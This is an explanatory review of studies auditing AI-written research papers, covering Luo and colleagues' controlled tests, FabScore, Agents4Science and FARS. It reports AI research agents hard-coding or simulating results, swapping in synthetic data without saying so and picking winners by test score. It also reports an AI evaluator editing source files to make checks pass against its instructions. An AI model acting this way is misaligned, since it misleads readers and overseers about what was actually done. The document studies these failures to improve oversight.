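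The old papers, and the published account of their errors, may have been in the models' training data. The team therefore made a second set from trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error, and Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in that set. Gomenyuk (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that two other Claude models scored the reviews against a fixed answer key, without being told who had written each one. The key leaves less room for the judges to favour another Claude model, though judges from another company would have been better.

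The 99% figure is hard to reconcile with Hamroun's top figure of 60.5% from the same month. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference, since two of Hamroun's four were open-weight models, which tend to be weaker. The type of error also matters. Biased assignment of patients to groups is a textbook flaw that any guide to reviewing trials warns against, whereas Hamroun planted flaws specific to each article's field. A detection rate depends on both the reviewer and the set of errors, so a figure from one test can't be applied to another.

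The comparison with people is also not quite even. The *BMJ* reviewers did not know that the papers contained planted errors, and they had other work to do. A model with a one-sentence prompt is in a similar position, unlike one with 978 lines of instructions. Nobody asked human reviewers to read the papers that Zubeldia and colleagues or Litvak had altered. Li accepts that AI is strong at spotting errors but argues that the medical test has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences, where much of the work is judging the quality of the science.

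Even so, the best models are now much better than the average reviewer at finding planted errors of a familiar kind. These experiments give little support to the assumption that a human expert will catch what a model misses.

### Errors that leave no trace in the text

Researchers choose which errors to plant, and nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. Litvak warns that models may be good at detecting rare kinds and bad at detecting common ones. If so, the detection rates overstate how well models would detect errors in real papers.

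The more serious limit is that the errors were planted in the text. Zubeldia and colleagues edited the source text of a paper, and Litvak changed or deleted sentences. After such an edit, the text conflicts with another passage, a cited work or what an expert knows, or it lacks something it should contain, so a sufficiently good reader could find the error.

A write-up can misreport what a program did without contradicting itself. For example, The AI Scientist-v2 reported temperature scaling that it never applied. To estimate how often reviewers notice such defects, an audit must run the code first and then compare its findings with the reviews.

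To plant an error of this kind, a researcher would have to change the code and leave the manuscript alone. The sound and flawed manuscripts would then be identical. A reviewer who saw only the manuscript, however capable, would object to both equally often, so its detection rate would equal its false positive rate.

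## A controlled comparison with and without code and logs

One way around this problem is to give an auditor the same studies twice, first as papers alone and then with the files behind them. Luo and colleagues did this with the output of two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. In the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, a language model judged whether a study contained a particular fault. It was right in 53.7% of cases when it read only the paper, and in 81.5% when it also had the logs and code. Half the cases contained the fault, so guessing would have scored 50%.

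To build these cases, the team first examined how the two systems behave when nobody corrects them. It looked for four faults: picking easy benchmarks (shared datasets for comparing methods), letting test data leak into training, reporting convenient metrics, and choosing among results after seeing them.

### A task with no history

Both systems worked on an invented problem called symbolic pattern reasoning. Each item is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels a row "accept" if it meets all of several conditions, and "reject" otherwise. For example, the rule might require that the row has exactly three triangles, its fourth symbol is red, the number of squares is even, and the first triangle comes before the first circle. The research system has to design a method that learns the rule from labelled examples, test it, and write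 a paper about it.

The task had to be new because language models' training data includes descriptions of most public datasets, so a high score on one might come from memorization. Familiar datasets also differ in popularity, so a system that picked an easy one might have picked it because it was widely used. Because the team generated the data itself, it could corrupt the labels by a known amount and calculate the highest score to expect without cheating.

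The systems ran on their default language models, with one exception. The model that wrote code for The AI Scientist-v2 was no longer available, so the team replaced it with OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025.

### Benchmarks and metrics

For the first test, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless five-letter names, and shuffled their order in every run. They listed a "best known" score next to each name, with higher scores for easier datasets. Each system had to choose four datasets.

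Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and in 79.6% of 927 when the team removed the scores. The AI Scientist-v2 did respond to the scores. The share of its choices that came from the easiest of five difficulty levels rose from 18.0% without scores to 47.1% with them.

The instructions probably encouraged The AI Scientist-v2 to choose easier benchmarks. It had to justify its choice by how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths" and show improvements over the best known scores. A human student with the same instructions might also have avoided the hard datasets. The experiment shows that the system uses such scores when choosing benchmarks, but not that it would look for easy ones unprompted.

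The metric test offered two equally reasonable versions of accuracy. One weights each row by its number of different shapes, and the other by its number of different colours. The team then mislabelled 30% of the most complex rows in the test set, measuring complexity by shape in some runs and by colour in others, which pulled one metric below the other. A system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher one.

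Neither system consistently chose the more flattering metric. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was less flattering. When the instructions listed the colour metric first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist-v2 used neither metric in 16 of 40 runs and substituted measures such as training loss. This is careless and makes results hard to compare, but it isn't cherry-picking.

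### Scores that were too high to be honest

To look for leaked test data, the team flipped 20% of the labels at random without telling the systems. A method that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would disagree with the answer key on every flipped item, so it would score 80%. Because no method can predict which labels were flipped, a score far above 80% means that the method has seen the test labels or that the system tested it on something else. In other runs the team flipped 30% of the labels, which lowers the ceiling to 70%.

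The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in a fourth. Luo and colleagues found that in these runs the system had used only part of the supplied data or had generated its own dataset, although its instructions included a script for loading the full data. They found no leak. Some of the papers did not mention the change in data. A subsample would still contain flipped labels unless it were tiny, so the perfect scores probably come from synthetic data with no flipped labels.

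The instructions gave 80% or 70% as the best known score. A reader who saw only the paper could therefore take a score of 100% for a breakthrough.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, with 71.0% against 70%. Its code showed that it had tested on a subset, which the paper did not disclose. The score was unremarkable, since chance alone moves a score by about two points on a test of 500 items. The Agent Laboratory run described earlier, which secretly used a synthetic dataset, scored 66%, below the ceiling, so only the files could reveal the synthetic data.

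The results count against blatant use of the test labels, but a modest leak could have gone unnoticed. Several Agent Laboratory runs scored about 50%, which is what guessing would achieve on two equally common labels. A method that weak could gain ten or twenty points from leaked labels and still stay under the 80% ceiling.

### Choosing by the test score

In both systems, the component that picks the best experiment can see the test results. To measure how much those results affect its choice, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 research projects per system. The candidates ran from best to worst on training data, validation data (which researchers use for tuning) and test data.

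The team then inverted the test scores and left everything else unchanged. The candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test score, and vice versa. A system that chose properly, by validation results, would choose the same candidates as before. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the inverted ones.

| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, inverted | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, inverted |
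|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the worst candidate before the test scores were inverted, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. In Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift. The 200 trials are ten repeats of each of 20 projects, not 200 independent cases, so the study's tiny p-values overstate the evidence. However, the change from 0% to 49% is large enough to be convincing without them.

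The difference between the systems may come from how they choose. Agent Laboratory scores each candidate separately, whereas The AI Scientist-v2 compares all five at once, which makes an outstanding test score easier to notice. A careful researcher would also notice it and ask why a method that did badly in training and validation did so well on the test.

### How much the best of many runs overstates

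Post-hoc selection inflates results even if every run is sound. Suppose a method has a true accuracy of 80% and the test has 1,000 items. Luck in which items it gets right gives the score a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points. A single run is as likely to score a little too low as a little too high, so its expected score is 80%.

Suppose a system makes 20 independent runs and reports the best. Using a bell-curve approximation, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the expected reported score is 82.4%, about 2.4 points too high. If the paper compares this score with a single run of a baseline that also has a true accuracy of 80%, it will typically report an improvement of more than two points when there is none.

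The size of the test matters more than the number of attempts. Choosing the best of 20 attempts adds about 0.7 points when the test has 10,000 items, as in the symbol task, but more than 7 points when it has 100.

Scores from real runs are correlated, because the runs use the same test items and tend to fail on the same hard ones. This makes one run less likely to stand out by luck. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.5, the expected inflation is multiplied by √0.5, which reduces it from 2.4 points to about 1.7. The variants in a real search also differ in quality, so part of the top variant's lead may be genuine.

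A system can avoid inflating its test score by choosing the winning program on validation results and using the test set only once. Selection will then inflate only the validation score. If the system has already chosen by test score, an auditor with the logs can count the attempts and estimate how much of the reported gain could be due to luck. A reader with only the paper can't do this, and rerunning the winning program would only reproduce the inflated score.

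### What the auditor found

Luo and colleagues published the most detailed results of the audit in the earlier preprint. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 cases, half with the fault and half without. The auditor received the task description and a list of things to look for, and answered yes or no with its evidence. It had only the paper in one condition and the paper, logs and code in the other. Overall accuracy was 51.4% with the paper alone and 74.0% with the logs and code added.

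In the table, the figure before each slash is for the paper alone and the figure after it is for the paper with logs and code. The false positive rate is the share of sound cases that the auditor wrongly flagged.

| Fault | Accuracy | Share of faults found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% / 72.5% | 67% / 87% | 52% / 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% / 80.0% | 47% / 83% | 56% / 22% |
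| Metric misuse | 49.0% / 73.5% | 42% / 76% | 44% / 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% / 70.0% | 32% / 67% | 25% / 27% |
| Average | 51.4% / 74.0% | 47.0% / 78.3% | 44.3% / 30.0% |

Detection of data leakage improved most with access to the code and logs, which makes sense because a line of code that puts test items into the training set is hard to dispute. Benchmark choice had the highest false positive rate even with the files. Whether a choice of benchmarks is inappropriate is partly a matter of opinion, so it can't be determined from logs alone.

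With the paper alone, the auditor missed post-hoc selection more often than any other fault. Adding the code and logs raised the share it found from 32% to 67% but did not improve the false positive rate. An AI research system normally tries many things, so the logs of a sound project also contain many discarded runs, and the auditor has to work out how the system chose among them.

The later version adds a fifth fault, dataset fabrication, which the team defines broadly as any undisclosed replacement, alteration, subsampling or synthesis of data, so a case need not contain an invented result. The new category alone can't explain the rise in accuracy from 74.0% to 81.5%. If accuracy on the other four faults had stayed the same and all five counted equally, the auditor would have had to score more than 100% on the fifth. Either the auditor or the older cases must have changed too.

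### If one paper in five is flawed

Half the audit cases were flawed, which suits an experiment, but the proportion among real submissions may be different. Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers contained a particular fault. At the preprint's average rates, an auditor with the code and logs would flag 157 of the flawed papers and 240 of the 800 sound ones, so about 40% of its flags would be right. With only the papers, it would flag 94 flawed papers and 354 sound ones, so 21% of its flags would be right, compared with 20% if it flagged papers at random.

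The auditor's verdict is more useful when it clears a paper than when it flags one. Of the 603 papers the auditor clears with the files, 43 (7%) contain the fault. Of the 552 it clears from the text alone, 106 (19%) do, so a clean verdict based on the text gives an editor almost no information about whether a paper has the fault.

The main text of the later version does not state false positive rates, but readers can estimate them roughly from its accuracy and F1 scores. Luo and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.42 for the paper alone and 0.81 with the files. With equal numbers of flawed and sound cases, the accuracy and F1 scores imply that the auditor with files found about 79% of the faults and wrongly flagged about 16% of the sound cases. If one paper in five were flawed, a little over half of that auditor's flags would be right, compared with about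 a quarter from the paper alone.

These calculations cover one fault at a time, but a real audit would look for several. If the preprint's false positives were independent, 77% of sound papers would receive at least one of the four flags even when the reviewer has the files. The false positives probably overlap, but the share can't be lower than 42%, the false-positive rate for benchmark choice alone. An editor could use such flags to decide where a person should look, but not to reject papers.

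The assumed 20% rate of flawed papers may be much too low for AI-written work. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 114 of 135 papers produced by newer agents had integrity defects. At that rate, 93% of the preprint auditor's flags would be correct when it had the files, but about 63% of the papers it cleared would also be flawed, making its clean verdicts less reliable than its flags.

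### Faults that the team put there

Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the two systems' output, so the team created those cases itself. For data leakage, it edited a system's code so that the training set included the test set, then altered the logs to match. No edits to the manuscripts are described. If there were none, accuracy from the paper alone was guaranteed to be near 50%.

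The other two faults in the preprint, easy benchmarks and post-hoc selection, occurred naturally, which makes them a fairer test. Average accuracy in detecting them rose from 55.5% with the paper alone to 71.3% with the files, a gain of about 16 points, compared with almost 30 points for the two injected faults. The headline difference therefore probably overstates how much the files help with natural faults. Deliberate edits tend to be cruder than the leaks that occur in practice, such as tuning a method over many rounds with test results influencing each new attempt.

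The instructions also helped the auditor a lot by naming the fault and describing its symptoms. Luo and colleagues call the tool a "rule-guided forensic prompting framework" rather than a general auditor. The first symptom listed for post-hoc selection is a test score well above both the training and validation scores. The inverted candidates had that pattern, but ordinary selection among similar runs may raise the test score by only a point or two. The published instructions for post-hoc selection also end by asking whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently because of a copying error. If the auditor received that wording, the 70% figure may underestimate its accuracy.

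The preprint used only one model for auditing, a May 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. AI reviewers' results differed widely in the planted-error tests, so another model could have done much better or worse with the same files.

The comparison also does not show which files matter. Luo and colleagues write that logs help most with benchmark choice, metrics and post-hoc selection, and that code adds more for faulty implementations, but their results table has no condition with logs alone or code alone. It therefore gives little guidance to a conference that wants to ask authors for only code or only logs.

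Both research systems are from 2025 and worked on one artificial task, so the rates at which they chose easy datasets or replaced data are a poor guide to current systems. But any system that shows test scores to the component that picks the winner is at risk of the selection problem, however capable its language model is.

### What running the code adds

The auditor in this experiment read code and logs but ran nothing, and no human did the same job for comparison. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) included both code execution and a human comparison, on a smaller scale. They built MechEvalAgent, an evaluator based on Claude Code that reads a study's report and plan, runs its code, and tests whether its findings hold on new data or another model.

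The comparison tested the evaluator on 30 studies in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a language model's behaviour by finding the internal parts responsible for it. An AI agent produced 20 of them, ten that repeated published work and ten on open questions. The other ten were repositories by human researchers. Three of the paper's authors served as experts. One expert assessed each study, completing the same yes-or-no checklists as the evaluator and rerunning the code.

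MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checklist. Agreement fell to about 45% on average for versions with less access. One read only the report, and another could see all the files but not run them.

Part of that drop follows from the questions, so it is weaker evidence for execution than it looks. Some checklist items ask whether the code runs and whether the results can be reproduced, which nobody can establish by reading. The weakened evaluators also tended to mark an item as failed when they couldn't check it, which is how agreement on yes-or-no questions can fall below 50%. In the study by Luo and colleagues, reading was enough for a large improvement because the questions were about what the system had done, which the logs recorded.

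The counts of individual problems are more informative. The experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 others. If all 51 are real, it found 118 of the 138 known failures, compared with the experts' 87. If none are real, 43% of its reports were false alarms. The experts rated the quality of its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that most of the 51 are real, but they were judging their own system. MechEvalAgent had three attempts at each study, and a failure reported in any attempt counted.

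Some of the 51 disagreements reflect different readings of the checklist. For example, the evaluator marked repeated blocks of code as redundant when the experts did not. But most concerned reproducibility and generalisation, which take people the longest to check. The experts needed 2.2 hours per study on average, while the evaluator usually took less than 30 minutes for an AI-generated study and about an hour for a human one.

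In one study, the AI agent looked for the parts of a model that predict acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of its success. MechEvalAgent followed the stated method and got 0.72. The results differed because the agent's code used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. The reported correlation was not inflated, but it did not come from the experiment the report described. The human expert had found no problem with the study.

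The code also showed Bai and colleagues that one criticism of an agent was unfair. An expert had criticised the agent's study for switching to a different model without justification, but the program switched only after the intended model had failed to load.

Over 90% of the 30 studies, including human ones, had at least one reproducibility failure. A failure didn't necessarily mean that a study's results were false. Many failures were crashes or missing packages, which the AI agents often fixed a few steps later. One human repository lacked the files for two reported sets of experiments, so nobody could rerun those experiments, but they may well have been sound.

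The experts found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. For example, in a study of how models process instructions in several languages, the report gave a neuron an effect of +0.13 on the whole task. An expert noticed that the figure came only from translation. MechEvalAgent had run the code but did not catch the error.

In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a study's source files to make a check pass, although its instructions forbade edits. It also altered code that it was supposed to copy exactly, or ran selected functions instead of the whole program. The team restricted its access to files and used version control to detect changes. Without a record of changes, a successful rerun by an AI evaluator may show only that the evaluator's own version of the code works.

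## Audits that run the code of AI-written papers

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSCORE*, checked the results reported in 144 AI-written papers. Their tool, FabScore, gives a coding agent each paper and its code. The agent compares each reported result with the code and its saved output, and runs the code if reading isn't enough to decide. It confirmed 50.0% of 6,978 results, found a conflict in 21.2%, and could not decide on the other 28.8%.

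FabScore labels every such conflict a "fabrication". The label covers results that no experiment produced, but also metric bugs, wrong dataset names, and numbers from a different run, which other auditors would call misattributed. Because the label implies no finding about intent, "mismatch" is a better word.

### How FabScore checks a paper

The agent first lists the paper's claims. It counts every figure and every number in a results table as a claim, plus any number in the text of the results section that isn't in a table. It skips settings, such as the batch size, and statements without a number, such as "significant improvement". This produces about 48 claims per paper.

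The agent then reads the code and other files without running anything. It can settle a claim at this stage if the program plainly does something different from what the paper describes, or if a saved file confirms or contradicts the reported number. To confirm a figure from a saved image, the agent must also find the data behind the plot.

In a third step, the agent checks the claims that are still open by running the code on a server with one graphics processor. The agent is instructed to look for existing output first, and then to run only the smallest command that would settle the claim. If a file is missing, the agent must try to regenerate it with the authors' scripts before giving up.

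Each claim ends up with one of six verdicts:

- Verified: the code, the saved files or a new run support the claim.
- Data fabrication: the code uses different data from the data in the paper.
- Experiment fabrication: the code carries out a different procedure, or computes the metric wrongly.
- Result fabrication: the data and procedure match the paper, but the number doesn't.
- No code files: nothing in the files relates to the claim.
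- Insufficient evidence: some relevant material exists, but too little to decide.

Missing code never counts as a mismatch on its own, which protects authors who released only part of their work. If a claim has several defects, the agent records only the one that comes first in the workflow, in the order wrong data, wrong procedure, wrong result.

Chen and colleagues describe the verified half of the claims as "successfully reproduced", but a claim can count as verified merely because its number matches a saved file. They don't report how many of the verified claims the agent reran.

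### Rates by source

Thirty of the papers came from the first version of The AI Scientist, which worked from human-written code templates. Another 30 came from MLR-Agent, a simpler research system without templates, and 30 came from FARS, a 2026 system built by the company Analemma. The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author. Chen and colleagues included all 27 accepted papers with available code and 27 of the rejected ones.

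| Source | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Mismatched | Papers with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

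The accepted conference papers had a far smaller share of mismatched claims than the rejected ones. Much of that gap comes from missing evidence, since FabScore couldn't check 68.5% of the claims in the accepted papers. Of the claims it could decide, 37% in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones were mismatches. Sixteen of the 27 accepted papers had at least one mismatch, compared with 22 of the 27 rejected ones, a difference that chance could produce in groups this small.

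The audit did not cover the 21 of the conference's 48 accepted papers that had no available code, and their mismatch rate could be higher or lower.

The claim-level and paper-level rates in the last two columns of the table have opposite weaknesses. A few papers can dominate the claim-level rate, because one faulty evaluation script can spoil every cell in a large table. At Agents4Science, 38 papers account for all 1,027 mismatches, an average of 27 each. In the paper-level rate, a paper with one miscopied cell counts as much as a paper whose results are all invented.

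Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS did well because it used newer models and divided the work between several agents. They think fixed datasets and templates helped The AI Scientist, which had no data mismatches. Both explanations are plausible, but the sources differ in too many ways for the comparison to test them. The Agents4Science papers also had human co-authors, who may have introduced some of the mismatches.

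The concern dates back to *MLR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended research tasks that introduced MLR-Agent and shares some researchers with FabScore. It found invented or invalid results in about 80% of the tasks whose output the team inspected. FabScore found a lower rate for MLR-Agent, 50% of papers, but the two studies used different definitions and counted different things, so the lower rate is not evidence of progress.

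### Three mismatches in detail

Submission 220 to Agents4Science is about BiCA, a method in which a person and an AI system adapt to each other while working together. The paper reports a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5, and defines success as reaching the goal within a limited number of steps. The evaluation script produces a success rate by adding random noise drawn from a bell curve to a fixed rate of 0.85, rather than by counting successes.

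The number was an important one. *Co-Alignment* (2025), a preprint on the same method, reports 85.5% in its abstract, compared with 70.3% for the baseline. A rerun would have seemed to confirm the figure because it was hard-coded, and the scatter would have looked like ordinary variation between runs, but anyone who opens the script can easily see the problem.

The second case is a FARS paper, FA0291. One of its tables reports a change of about 10 percentage points in the true positive rate, the share of real cases that a method detects. The results file gives 2.2 points for that setting, and no file in the repository supports a figure near 10 or shows where it came from. A reader can find this error by comparing the table with the results file, without reading the code.

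Submission 307 claims that its method for detecting anomalies in changing networks beats earlier ones by 15–30% on real datasets. The repository contains no such comparison. Its F1 scores are hard-coded, and a nearby comment says that the program creates synthetic data for demonstration. FabScore filed this under data because it gives data problems priority, although the hard-coded scores are just as serious.

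### What reading, logs and reruns each found

FabScore's 1,479 mismatches fall into three groups, and a language model sorted the mismatches in each group by reason.

| Where the conflict lies | Mismatches | Most common reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 99 | Synthetic data in place of real data (64.6%); wrong or non-existent dataset name (21.2%) |
| Experimental procedure | 1,174 | Simulated or hard-coded values (44.6%); wrong formula or metric (24.0%); steps that differ from the paper (18.8%) |
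| Reported result | 206 | Conflict with stored logs or files (85.9%); conflict with a rerun (10.2%); impossible value (2.9%) |

Conflicts with stored logs or files account for about 177 mismatches and conflicts with a rerun for about 21, or 1.4% of the total. Most of the others are kinds a reader can see in the code, such as a typed-in value or a wrong formula. Chen and colleagues don't say how many of the procedural mismatches the agent noticed only while running something.

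FabScore's design keeps the number of problems credited to reruns low, so a low number doesn't mean that reruns are nearly useless. A rerun can be credited only for a claim that reading left unresolved, and even then the agent reuses old output if it can. If a rerun gives a different number and the code also departs from the paper's method, the mismatch counts as procedural because that category takes priority, which lowers the number further. Long experiments were also often impractical to run.

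The sorting is also imprecise. Human experts checked a sample and disagreed with the agent in 25 cases. In 18 of these, the agent had attributed the problem to the reported result, while the experts attributed it to the procedure. The agent tended to stop once it found a conflict between the paper and the log, without checking what in the code had caused it.

To find out what reruns add, someone would have to run every program before reading it, then compare the problems found by running with those found by reading. FabScore does show that an auditor can find many mismatches with little computing if the authors have released their code and result files.

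### How many mismatches FabScore misses

Six people with experience in AI research checked FabScore's flags on 30 of the papers. Two of them judged each flag separately and then agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of the 144 flags raised with Claude Code as the agent, a precision of 98.6%, and 270 of the 337 raised with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a precision of 80.1%. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full audit because a false accusation of fabrication is serious.

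The experts saw the agent's explanation beside each claim, which may have made them more inclined to agree. Even so, two rejections out of 144 is a very good result. Codex's errors were also milder than its precision suggests. For 54 of the 67 flags they rejected, the experts thought the evidence was insufficient, rather than finding the claim sound.

Nobody measured recall, because that would have meant searching whole papers by hand for every mismatch. But the two agents' results give a rough upper limit on Claude Code's recall. If Codex found 270 real mismatches in these papers and Claude Code found 142, Claude Code found at most 53% of those that exist. The limit is approximate because the two agents may have divided the papers into claims differently. It still suggests that the audit missed many mismatches, and that 21.2% is more likely to be too low than too high.

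The unverifiable claims add more uncertainty. Based on the rates in the table, about 83% of them come from the accepted Agents4Science papers. Some lacked code, while others would have taken too long to run or were beyond the agent's abilities. The overall mismatch rate would stay at 21.2% if every unverifiable claim were sound and rise to 50% if every one were false. Neither extreme is likely, but the audit can't narrow the range.

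### Agents4Science and its reviewers

Researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI organised Agents4Science, held online on 22 October 2025. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first conference at which AI agents were both the main authors and the reviewers. It received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three AI reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored each one from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 also went to a human expert, and the organisers accepted 48.

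The AI reviewers had very different standards, with GPT-5 giving an average score of 2.30 and Gemini 4.23. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only favourable results. An automated search for each reference found at least one suspect entry in about 56% of submissions.

For the 38 papers in which FabScore had found mismatches, Chen and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the AI reviews had raised a concern about each mismatched claim. The reviews had done so for 142 of 1,027 claims, or 13.8%. They flagged 51.9% of data mismatches and 32.5% of result mismatches, but only 10.2% of procedural mismatches, which were by far the most numerous.

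Most of the successful reviews relied on the text alone. Of the 49 reviews that touched on at least one mismatch, 63.3% pointed to a contradiction inside the paper, and 4.1% pointed to a conflict between the paper and its code. In one example of the first kind from Bianchi and colleagues, a reviewer noticed that the text reported an R² (a measure of how well a model fits the data) of 0.0148 while the table had 0.005. A program that adds noise to a fixed success rate may leave no such contradiction in the paper.

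The 13.8% figure somewhat understates how well the reviewers did. A table with 40 invented cells counts as 40 misses, although a reviewer would normally object to the table once. Of the 114 reviews of these papers, 49 raised at least one relevant concern, which could be enough to get a paper rejected even if the reviewer didn't know what the code had done. The comparison also starts from FabScore's list, so it leaves out any problems that the reviewers found and FabScore missed.

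### The conference's own code audits

The conference published separate automated audits. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* lists them beside the review scores, with a link to the full report where one is available. At least some of the audits came too late to affect the decisions. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) gives 5 October as the decision date, but the reports on submissions 284 and 295 are dated 14 October.

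These audits work differently from FabScore. Claude Code reads a whole submission and writes a report on matters such as whether the code is complete, the results look authentic, and the program matches the paper. The report gives one overall rating, such as medium, high or critical.

Submission 295, on using a language model to discover catalysts, received the worst rating. According to Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on the paper, the program returns random numbers where the paper reports quantum-mechanical calculations. The paper reports more than 250 candidate materials, but without a password for OpenAI's service the program falls back on three hard-coded ones. No part of the code could have produced the data files behind the figures.

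The audit shows that this code did not generate the published results, but it does not determine what did. The paper reports that 82% of the candidates were stable, meaning they fell below 50 on an energy scale. One placeholder function draws a random value between 0 and 200 on that scale, which would make about 25% of candidates stable, and another would make about half of them stable. Neither is close to 82%, so the figure probably came from somewhere else. The audit mentions other code, manual calculation and fabrication as possibilities.

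Submission 325, which the conference accepted, shows how hard the ratings are to interpret. The paper describes a system in which AI checkers oversee other AI systems, and claims 95% accuracy. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* found that the checkers were stand-ins that looked for keywords and added random noise. The demonstration reached 76.7% accuracy and never delegated a task, although delegation is the paper's main idea. The files contain none of the benchmark data the paper reports using.

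The rating was still only medium, because the code was complete, ran properly and contained no typed-in results. The authors had also disclosed in an accompanying file that the checkers were stand-ins. The rating thus combines software quality with the paper's truth, and an editor who saw only "medium" would not learn that the central result had no support. The heading "agent reproducibility" is also misleading, because it refers to whether the authors documented their use of AI tools.

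The same rating can reflect different kinds of problems. Submission 197 also received a medium rating, but for working code with missing experimental data. Submission 213 was rated high, partly because three scripts shared a bug in the evaluation logic. A high rating doesn't necessarily mean that the results are false. The main objection in the report on submission 284, also rated high, was that the results were stored elsewhere. That report also wrongly claimed that some real OpenAI models did not exist.

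### FARS under human review

FARS had by far the fewest mismatches, with about five across three of its 30 papers. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a planning stage that turns each idea into a list of separate experiments. A control program then runs them one at a time and checks that the output is complete, so the agent doesn't decide alone whether it has finished. Before writing, another agent links each main claim to the files that support it, and the numbers in the draft are then checked against those files.

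That last check resembles part of what FabScore does, so it probably explains some of the 97.9% verification rate. It is also an improvement over earlier systems. FARS treats negative results as publishable, which removes one reason to describe a failed experiment as a success.

In its first public run, FARS produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Analemma then recruited volunteer reviewers and gave them the code, logs and raw output along with the papers. They wrote 282 usable reviews of 140 papers and flagged integrity problems in 39 of those papers (27.9%), compared with FabScore's rate of 10%.

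The two rates differ partly because the reviewers also looked for non-existent references, mathematical errors and unfair experimental designs, whereas FabScore checks only numbers and figures. But the reviewers found problems of the kind that FabScore should catch, too. Sixteen of the reviews with a formal flag described fabricated results, and 20 described methods or baselines that did not exist as reported. FabScore's sample was small, and with a count of three papers out of 30, the true rate for FARS could easily be 20%.

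The human figure also has weaknesses. A second reviewer flagged at most eight of the 39 flagged papers, though some papers had only one reviewer. Reviewers disclosed using a language model in 74.5% of the reviews, mostly for polishing and summaries. Two of the named reviewers had also worked on FARS. Tang and colleagues conclude that the review "reliably" caught the most serious failures, but they had no list of known failures to check this against.

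Flags were much more common in reviews with low scores. They appeared in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a paper 0 out of 10 and in 2.0% of those that gave it 6, the highest score awarded. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that integrity problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. But the problems may have caused the low scores, since a reviewer who finds an invented result will naturally mark the paper down. The pattern is therefore not a reason to skip auditing a paper that reads well.

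Most FARS papers presented too little evidence. Reviewers criticised the experiments in 92.9% of reviews, most often for covering too few datasets or settings. A reported number can match its log even when the experiment is too small to support the conclusion.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) shows the same trade-off between coding agents. It reports fabricated results in roughly a third of Claude Code's papers, but in fewer than one in ten of Codex's. Codex often presented its work as a pilot study, so it had less to invent. But 41.0% of its papers had experiments too small to support firm conclusions, compared with 25.6% for Claude Code.

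## A benchmark with complete records of 135 research attempts

FabScore could not decide more than a quarter of the results it examined, often because too little of the code or output was public. A benchmark can largely avoid this problem by keeping everything its agents produce. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents the same 15 open research problems and collected a paper, code and logs from each of the 135 attempts. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, and none met all the conditions for a valid follow-up paper.

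### Problems set by scientists

Ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, supplied the problems. For each problem, they chose one of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and proposed a follow-up that they believed was unpublished and would deserve publication if done well. Some problems have a clear target, such as finding a rule for choosing measurements that reconstructs a function faster than two existing rules. About half are exploratory. In one, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, and must first decide which experiment would answer that.

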